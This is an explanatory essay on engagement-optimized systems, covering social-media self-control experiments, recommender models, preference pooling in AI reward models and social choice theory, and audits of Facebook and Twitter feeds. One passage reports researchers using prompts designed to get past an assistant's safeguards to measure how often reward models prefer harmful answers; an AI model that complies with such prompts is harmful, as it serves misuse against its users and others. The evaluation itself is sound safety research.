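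In 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and answered four surveys three weeks apart.

A randomly chosen group could use the app to set a daily time limit for each of the other apps, though nobody paid them to do so. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Someone whose impulses match her considered wishes doesn't need such a tool, because she can simply stop. Yet over 12 weeks this group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 16 per cent, and until the final weeks 78 per cent of its members kept limits that restricted their use. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

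The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Even after the payments stopped, people in this group used the apps less than the control group, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the next three. This suggests that use is partly a habit, which weakens when people use the apps less for a while.

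Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of daily use, or 48 minutes. This is more than twice the 22-minute effect of time limits measured in the experiment, because the model allows for habits fading further over the long run. The 48-minute estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds.

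Neither figure necessarily applies to everyone. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more effective. But the modelled effect of self-control problems grew when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the national population.

People also differed a great deal. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A designer who treated everyone as a compulsive user would misjudge quite a few of them.

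People can also use a product too much and still be better off for having it. The brief puts the cost of overuse at roughly $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. Estimates of consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for individual platforms. The same is possible in the party host's model. In the worked example, an overrun of 2.5 items in a visit of 7.5 cancelled the whole benefit, but only because the items were worth little more than the alternative. If v were 3 instead of 1.5, the same overrun would leave the user with a utility of 7.5. So even if people would rather do without a third of their use, we can't conclude from that alone whether they would be better off without the service.

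The effects on well-being were small. The group being paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a well-being index, mostly because its members could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Is the considered self the right judge?

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so their formula leaves out any pleasure the user gets during the overrun. If each item she views during the overrun is worth 0.4 to her as idle fun, the feed that was worth zero is now worth 1, and the operators have a better case for it. We can't determine from the behavioural data how much the fun should count.

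Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". They add that quick, automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people are well practised in a predictable setting. A user may judge what she enjoys better when she scrolls past worthy but tedious articles than when she fills in a survey. Philosophers have deeper objections to the idea of a true self, and these matter most when somebody proposes to correct people's choices.

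It is possible to build a similar model without any inner selves. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two qualities: enrichment, which is whatever the user really wants to get out of it, and temptation, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score on

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on enrichment. Her ratings follow the same formula with a larger λ, on the assumption that people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. Ratings are then a better guide than clicks, but temptation can still colour them.

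This model also explains why a service can't simply recommend whatever is most enriching. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight with little else to do. Anwar and colleagues don't have to say which self is the real one, but they make the same judgement when they assume that enrichment is what counts.

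Kleinberg and colleagues' original model also assumes that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, including the overrun. This is roughly right, since people in the control group of Allcott's experiment underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent. But someone who underestimates the overrun may keep visiting a feed that leaves her slightly worse off, so her utility could fall below zero. The model also assumes that users don't change, which conflicts with the evidence on habits, and that every item comes from the same fixed mix, so the feed doesn't adapt during a visit.

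The user in this model can only stay or leave, whereas real users sometimes try to train their feeds. Shirali (2025) studies what that takes in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. She decides deliberately whether to start a song, but how long she keeps listening depends on impulse. Suppose she listens for 20 minutes each time she starts the singer's music and 5 minutes each time she starts calm music. A service that maximizes listening time will do better by suggesting the singer unless the listener turns down more than three-quarters of those suggestions.

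With each refusal she gives up something now in return for better suggestions later, so refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm, while those who don't end up serving its objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes the necessary horizon much shorter. Without such a signal, steering is probably hardest for impulsive users, who have the most to gain from it.

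### Would a more patient company do better?

In the party host's model, optimizing for long-term visits instead of short-term measures only partly protects users. A company that cared about next year's visits would avoid driving the user away, but she keeps coming as long as her utility isn't negative, so the company has no reason to leave her with much more than zero.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a similar problem in a model where users have no impulsive side and always choose the option they value most. At each visit, a service recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everybody, while niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and are slightly unpleasant to the rest. The service measures only whether the user took something, and this measure doesn't distinguish a delighted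 user from a mildly pleased one.

When popular items have an average value of 1, a user who sees two of them takes one about 84 per cent of the time, so discovering that she loves niche items can raise her engagement by at most 16 percentage points. The service can find such people only by showing niche items to everyone, which makes most users take items less often. Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any given degree of patience, maximizing engagement means never showing anyone a niche item if niche fans are rare enough.

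They compare this with a policy that starts by offering each user one popular and one niche item. The policy keeps offering both to people who choose the niche items often enough, and switches everyone else to popular items only. The table shows how the results change with the company's patience, which the model represents by how much the next visit counts relative to the current one.

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
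|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient company would give up almost no engagement by adopting the policy that is better for users. But if it still ranks its options by engagement, it will choose popular items for a gain of a hundredth of a per cent, and users will lose the benefits of the better policy.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how the model defines niche tastes. If one user in a hundred loves niche items, those items are worth 99 to that user, and if only one in a thousand does, they are worth 999. The average gain therefore stays large however rare the fans are, and it goes entirely to them. Real tastes are unlikely to be so extreme, but the same conflict appeared in simulations with a smoother spread of tastes once few enough users liked niche items. Time limits wouldn't help these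 users, because they already choose sensibly from what the service shows them, which never includes the things they would value most.

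## What is lost when many people's choices are pooled into one objective?

A developer who pools users' choices into one objective can lose track of how strongly people feel, how much they disagree, and how their choices affect others. This can happen even if every user chooses consistently and would stand by the choice after thinking it over.

### How strongly people feel

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of a service. Seventy mildly prefer version A, which is worth 1 more to each of them than version B. Version A badly harms the other 30, who lose 5 each. Everyone picks the version that is better for them, so A wins by 70 to 30. But total welfare, the sum of all the gains and losses, changes by

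70 × 1 − 30 × 5 = −80

An operator who gives everyone A follows the choices accurately but leaves the group worse off. The vote would still be 70 to 30 if the minority lost 1 each or 50 each. A raises the total only if they lose less than about 2.33 each, and the choices don't show whether they do. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score A about 0.85 higher than B, and more comparisons of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

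*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly better for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. Family income here is "hidden context", the paper's term for something that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

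They prove that when there is hidden context, the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks options by their Borda count. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule in the 18th century that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them. For a reward model, the equivalent is an option's average chance of winning a comparison:

Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the other options b

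The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so it doesn't help the 30 people harmed by A. It can help them when there are more options. Suppose the developer also collects comparisons with a third version, C, which everyone likes less than B but the 30 still prefer to A.

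| Options compared | A's Borda count | B's Borda count | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | 30% | A |
| A, B, C | 70% | 65% | A |
| A, B, C and a near-copy of C | 70% | 77% | B |

A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, whatever the other option is. B loses to A but always beats C, so B's average win rate rises as C appears more often. The economist Eric Maskin defends this kind of effect in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). He argues that if someone ranks other options between two candidates, that person's preference between the two is probably stronger. Here, the 30 people rank C between B and A, which is some evidence that they strongly dislike A.

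The near-copy of C changes the winner even though it reveals nothing new about anyone's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but then they must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as the same.

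Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and average utility rank options identically if people's individual differences follow the same pattern for every option. In general, though, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. The Borda count tends to give less weight to very strong likes and dislikes than an average does. That is bad for the students who need grants, but the researchers point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

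The researchers also tested pooling on data that Anthropic had collected for training assistants. Some raters had judged which answers were more helpful, and others had judged which were less harmful. Using prompts designed to get past an assistant's safeguards, the researchers measured how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the harmful answer 3.7 per cent of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness judgements did so 52.4 per cent of the time. For a model trained on both sets, without labels to tell them apart, the figure was 25.1 per cent, a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for.

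### How large the loss can be

The loss may be smaller if people sometimes choose the option they like less. In the 70–30 example, suppose everyone's choices follow the formula that developers normally use to fit reward models. Someone who gains 1 from A then picks it 73 per cent of the time, while someone who loses 5 picks it less than 1 per cent of the time. A's share of the choices falls from 70 to 51 per cent because people with weak preferences more often pick the option they like less. But the choices reflect the strength of preferences only up to a point, since a person who would lose 50 is hardly less likely to pick A than one who would lose 5.

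Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what remains of the problem. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what was possible. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β represents how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

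(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then reveal less about how much they care.

The proof uses a population that splits evenly on every comparison. For example, let β be 5, and suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining four-fifths value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and each other answer has an average of 0.08. Yet users split almost exactly 50–50 on every pair of answers, so a developer can only guess which answer is special.

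When β is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice this minimum, even with no limit on how far the assistant may drift from the starting model. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, because the reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, while the limit may leave the assistant choosing mainly between answers that people rarely compared. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum with or without the limit. It trains the assistant towards a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat, on average, in direct comparisons.

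These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which means it got about 78 per cent of the utility that the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08. People probably differ less in how strongly they prefer one coffee to another than in how much they need college aid, so the losses could be larger where more is at stake.

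One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly into two strongly opposed camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### What to do about disagreement

Even a developer who knew exactly how strongly everyone felt would have to decide how to combine their conflicting preferences. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first answer.

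Training can also hide a disagreement that the reward model recorded. In the last step of RLHF, under ideal conditions, the odds of the assistant giving answer A rather than B are

starting odds × e^(s × (r_A − r_B))

where s is how hard the developer optimizes for reward. If A and B start out equally likely and the raters split 70–30, then s = 1 produces A 70 per cent of the time, which matches the split. At s = 5, the assistant gives A 98.6 per cent of the time, and the minority's answer almost disappears.

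Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to merge conflicting preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of doing this with an example of 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
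| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with 12 voters preferring A to B, 13 preferring B to C, and 15 preferring C to A. Three respectable voting rules pick different winners. The Borda count picks C. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority, picks B.

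In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must place X above Y. No single person may dictate the result. The collective order of X and Y must depend only on how people order those two.

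An AI developer who pools rankings therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. The Borda count violates the last one, which is why C could affect the contest between A and B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every method of learning from preferences contains some collective decision rule, whether or not its designers thought of it as one.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out useful ways of pooling preferences. Some rules can still be better than others, and some real groups may not disagree in ways that cause trouble. The loss in the 70–30 example comes from ignoring how strong people's preferences are, which Arrow's framework leaves out. The theorem doesn't explain that loss, because majority rule satisfies all four conditions when there are only two options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue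 that adding information about how much people gain or lose is the most promising way around Arrow's result.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Arrow's view that comparing different people's utilities "has no meaning". If he was right, the total of −80 is meaningless too, because it assumes that one person's loss of 5 outweighs five other people's gains of less than 1 each. Such comparisons are also hard to make in practice. Maskin notes that an observer can check a claimed ranking by offering the person a choice, but has no similar test of how strongly someone claims to prefer an option, and people have reason to exaggerate. Still, rough comparisons may be enough when the differences are large. Nobody needs an exact scale to judge that missing out on college is worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph about grants.

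Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the decision rule openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the same set of answers, and the developer merges the rankings with a stated voting rule, then trains a reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, and the developer combines the predicted ratings for a representative sample of the people affected. The assistant could also simulate a vote each time it answers, and could list several typical views instead of one winner. Simulated votes depend on predicting people's opinions correctly, which is likely to be hardest for groups that supplied little feedback.

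Another proposal is to build several assistants for people who disagree deeply, as a dinner party might split between two restaurants. That could divide people unnecessarily, and it won't work where everyone has to live with one system, such as one a national government adopts.

Any of these schemes may give people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. Honest ratings average 5, but the third rater can lower the average to 4 by rating the answer 0. Using the median removes that incentive, since it stays at 6 either way. But the median also doesn't reflect how strongly the third rater objects, which may be what the developer needs to know.

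### Effects on other people

In the cases so far, each person's choice has at least revealed which option they prefer. It may not if what they want depends on what everyone else is doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2025) tested this for TikTok and Instagram in experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while their classmates kept using theirs. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. Some students' answers could determine an actual offer involving real money. The table's figures come from a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). A positive number is the average payment students demanded to give up four weeks of access,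 and a negative number is what they would pay to have the platform switched off.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves while others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave, valued by users | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants leave, valued by users and non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than she would be if nobody on campus used it. Quitting alone would cost her another $55, leaving her $79 worse off, so she sensibly stays. Her daily use shows only that she prefers using TikTok to being left out while others use it, not that she is glad it exists. An A/B test of the app wouldn't show whether she'd prefer a campus without it, because students in both groups would still have classmates who use it. Standard estimates of consumer surplus have the same limitation because they assume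 everyone else's use stays the same.

The trap doesn't depend on weak self-control. Among users who wished their network could deactivate together, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave* (Donaldson, 2026) describes separate research from the University of New South Wales with a similar conclusion, that a platform can keep users it harms, without addicting them, if leaving would be worse for them than staying.

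The dollar figures have several limitations. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that college students don't represent all users. Four weeks is also a short time, and it isn't clear which way this biases the answers. Students might value a permanent shutdown more than a four-week one, because they would have time to find other ways to keep in touch, or less, because a month's break is a novelty. They could also switch to another app during the break, so the value of losing TikTok alone may differ from the value of losing all social media. Dollar averages also give more weight to students who can afford to pay more.

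Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46 per cent put a negative value on its presence, but 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. The questions differ, since one concerns a campus for a month and the other concerns the whole world, but the gap still suggests that many students have no settled view. The Instagram result also shows the problem of intensity again. Fewer than half of users valued its presence negatively, yet the average was negative, so a vote and a sum of values could lead to opposite decisions.

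About 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it switched off. Some may feel excluded, which is a real harm to them, while others may simply disapprove of how their classmates spend their time. A designer might reasonably count the exclusion and ignore the disapproval, but can't separate the two by looking only at how much students would pay.

AI assistants can also affect people who never use them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers optimize for each user's satisfaction, which leaves effects on other people mostly invisible. When someone asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel, for example, only that user can rate the answer, even though it may affect the other person in the quarrel.

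## What have engagement-ranked feeds done?

In 2018 Facebook replaced one engagement objective with another that it expected to be better for users. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to US regulators in 2021. Independent audits and experiments have since tested some of the same claims, mostly on Twitter, now X.

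### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would aim to help people interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the service.

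The new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points to each kind of interaction. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how a team chose the points in little more than a month. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also looked at experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how much the added feedback would increase posting.

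| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 or 30 (the two reports differ) |
| Substantial comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The company then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Before that step, seven substantial comments were worth more points than 200 likes. A comment needed only about five different words to be substantial, so congratulations on a new baby and an insult in an argument about abortion could both earn 30 points. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, noted that the document didn't mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

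The change worked by its own measure. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. A memo in November reported that links to BuzzFeed and other popular publishers got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

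The documents also describe publishers and political parties changing what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative, though the party may have preferred to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that the feed rewarded divisive posts, but the company had lost 13 per cent of its traffic, which may have influenced the complaint. In Spain, insults and threats on public political pages rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the clashes alone could explain the rise. The internal memos are better evidence of what was spreading, since the employees who wrote them had the company's data, though outsiders can't check their methods.

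### Which weights Facebook cut

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's ranking formula began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response than tapping "like". The theory may be right, but the formula gave anger and love the same value. Zuckerberg encouraged users to express dislike with the angry emoji, although this would lead Facebook to show them more posts of the same kind.

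In 2018 Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions to that of four likes. Its data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts containing misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Managers turned down several proposals to treat anger differently before the company cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes in 2020. That September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

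According to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. One reason may be that the angry reaction was rare. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, so removing it took away little information about what people enjoyed.

A cut to "downstream MSI" met more resistance. This factor raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI partly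 to improve users' well-being, but was now using it to decide whether to make the feed less harmful.

Some of Facebook's trouble came from people gaming the ranking. Until 2020 a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push content up the feed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that any optimization "gets exploited or taken advantage of". That explains the full stops but not a sincere argument between two relatives, because Facebook meant to reward long comments between relatives.

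The company also had a system that halved the scores of posts it judged harmful, but scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few scored as much as a billion and could still reach the top of the feed with half their score.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

Users choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might only reflect their choice of angry accounts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues designed their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of that choice. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The extension covered the screen during collection so that nobody saw the tweets early. They also collected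 the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in random order. For every tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side.

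The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| What participants rated | Effect of engagement ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
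| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people liked the feed's choices slightly more (+0.06) than the latest posts from accounts they followed. This rules out the simplest complaint about the feed, that it shows people things they don't want. The feed failed on political tweets, which people rated lower. An operator who tracked only average satisfaction would have seen the small improvement and missed this decline.

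The figure is also small for a system that increases engagement. Twitter's own randomized tests had shown that people spent more time on the service with this ranking than with a chronological feed. As in the party host's model, extra time was a poor measure of how much better off users were.

The engagement feed made readers feel more of every emotion measured, including happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test whether their rankings keep users coming back. The results for the tweets' content were similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers, so those results don't depend entirely on how partisan readers perceive anger.

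The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating about twenty tweets in a row isn't much like scrolling through a feed. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence. An algorithm that rewards anger gives people a reason to write angry tweets and helps angry accounts gain followers, and both effects would show up in the chronological feed too.

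### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers also used the ratings to build a third feed. They took the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from that person's twenty or so, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

The improvement looks less impressive in detail. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed showed fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed was more pleasant partly because it showed less from people who disagreed with the reader. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards also didn't differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

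The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of it. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostile content and avoided the extra one-sidedness. The feed also used people's actual answers, which a real service would have to predict.

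On Facebook, ranking by stated preference would have reduced the bias towards the user's own racial or religious group, whereas on Twitter it increased the share of posts from the user's own political side. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), the Facebook audit described earlier, Agan, Davenport and colleagues report that News Feed's bias remained even after they accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. In the US, own-group posts from the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high, on average, as other-group posts from the next quarter up.

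Agan and colleagues tested whether haste adds to such bias by having people in a laboratory choose films recommended by strangers, whose names suggested either the participant's own group or a different one. A recommender the researchers trained on rushed choices was more biased than one they trained on unhurried choices. They also argue that pooling users' clicks makes the problem worse, because the system can apply some users' prejudice to the feeds of people who don't share it.

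Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is different because people may prefer their own side deliberately. If so, asking people what they want mainly helps with biases they don't endorse. Another possible explanation is that people will admit to avoiding political opponents but not to avoiding friends of another race. Agan's team doubts this because participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and the friend suggestions showed no similar gap.

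In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react to whatever caught their attention. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged more with reliable sources while scrolling.

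In a later interview, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed sorted by the posts' total engagement. They resembled the engagement feed less than randomly arranged feeds did. Their political mix was about as wide as the engagement feed's, so in this case stated values didn't make the feeds one-sided.

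That result is encouraging, but it comes from only 20 people, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap between coins and clicks. People may also make more civic-minded choices when arranging a feed for a stranger than when arranging their own. The engagement feed was the same for everyone, so it was probably easier to beat than a personalized one.

### Why replies may mislead

Facebook gave its largest weights to comments, and X has given replies far more weight than likes. A study of X suggests why these weights might cause trouble. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to identify which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition or security, each post expressed, then compared those values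 with the users' own.

Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The values the algorithm tended to promote correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a second sample, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

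People's likes and reposts generally correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies didn't (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). A plausible explanation is that people like what they agree with but often reply to argue. If so, a ranking that weights replies heavily would show them more to argue with, even if it predicted every reply correctly.

The evidence on replies is thin, since it comes from 961 actions of all kinds by 149 people, and fewer than a tenth of such actions were replies. Epstein and colleagues also didn't test whether the weight on replies causes the mismatch. To test that, someone would have to change the weight for randomly chosen users and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

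### Do feeds change lasting attitudes?

The evidence is strongest on what engagement ranking selects. The Twitter audit, which compared feeds for the same people on the same day, and Facebook's internal research both found that such ranking can favour anger and hostility. The evidence on users' satisfaction with their feeds is more mixed. In the Twitter audit, people rated the political tweets selected by engagement ranking lower, but rated the whole selection slightly higher. Many Facebook users reported a worse feed after a change that also increased daily use.

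There is much less evidence that ranking causes a lasting increase in polarization. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about the other side right after reading a tweet, which doesn't show how they felt a week later. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. According to Milli and colleagues' summary of the study, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023, the switch had no significant effect on affective polarization between two weeks and three months after it began. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than the other.

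A related experiment by Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much people saw from like-minded sources on Facebook. According to Li and Gao, this didn't measurably change attitudes either. The result is some evidence against the idea that a more politically mixed feed softens opinions within a few months.

Later studies have also weakened critics' earlier claim that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards political extremes. These studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Some of those viewers had gone looking for the material.

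The null results from 2020 don't rule out other effects. The studies may have missed a change, and they lasted only a few months, while people form political loyalties over years. The findings also may not apply to every attitude or platform. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment on X in which the algorithmic feed moved political opinions towards conservative positions but didn't affect affective polarization.

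A larger gap is that experiments that change only some users' feeds can miss how ranking affects what people post. Politicians and publishers would still be writing for everyone else's engagement-ranked feeds. If the Polish party did turn negative because of Facebook's formula, users in both groups would see its negative posts, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the change. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone rightly said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed, but the formula could still have added to them.

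### How feeds rank posts in late 2026

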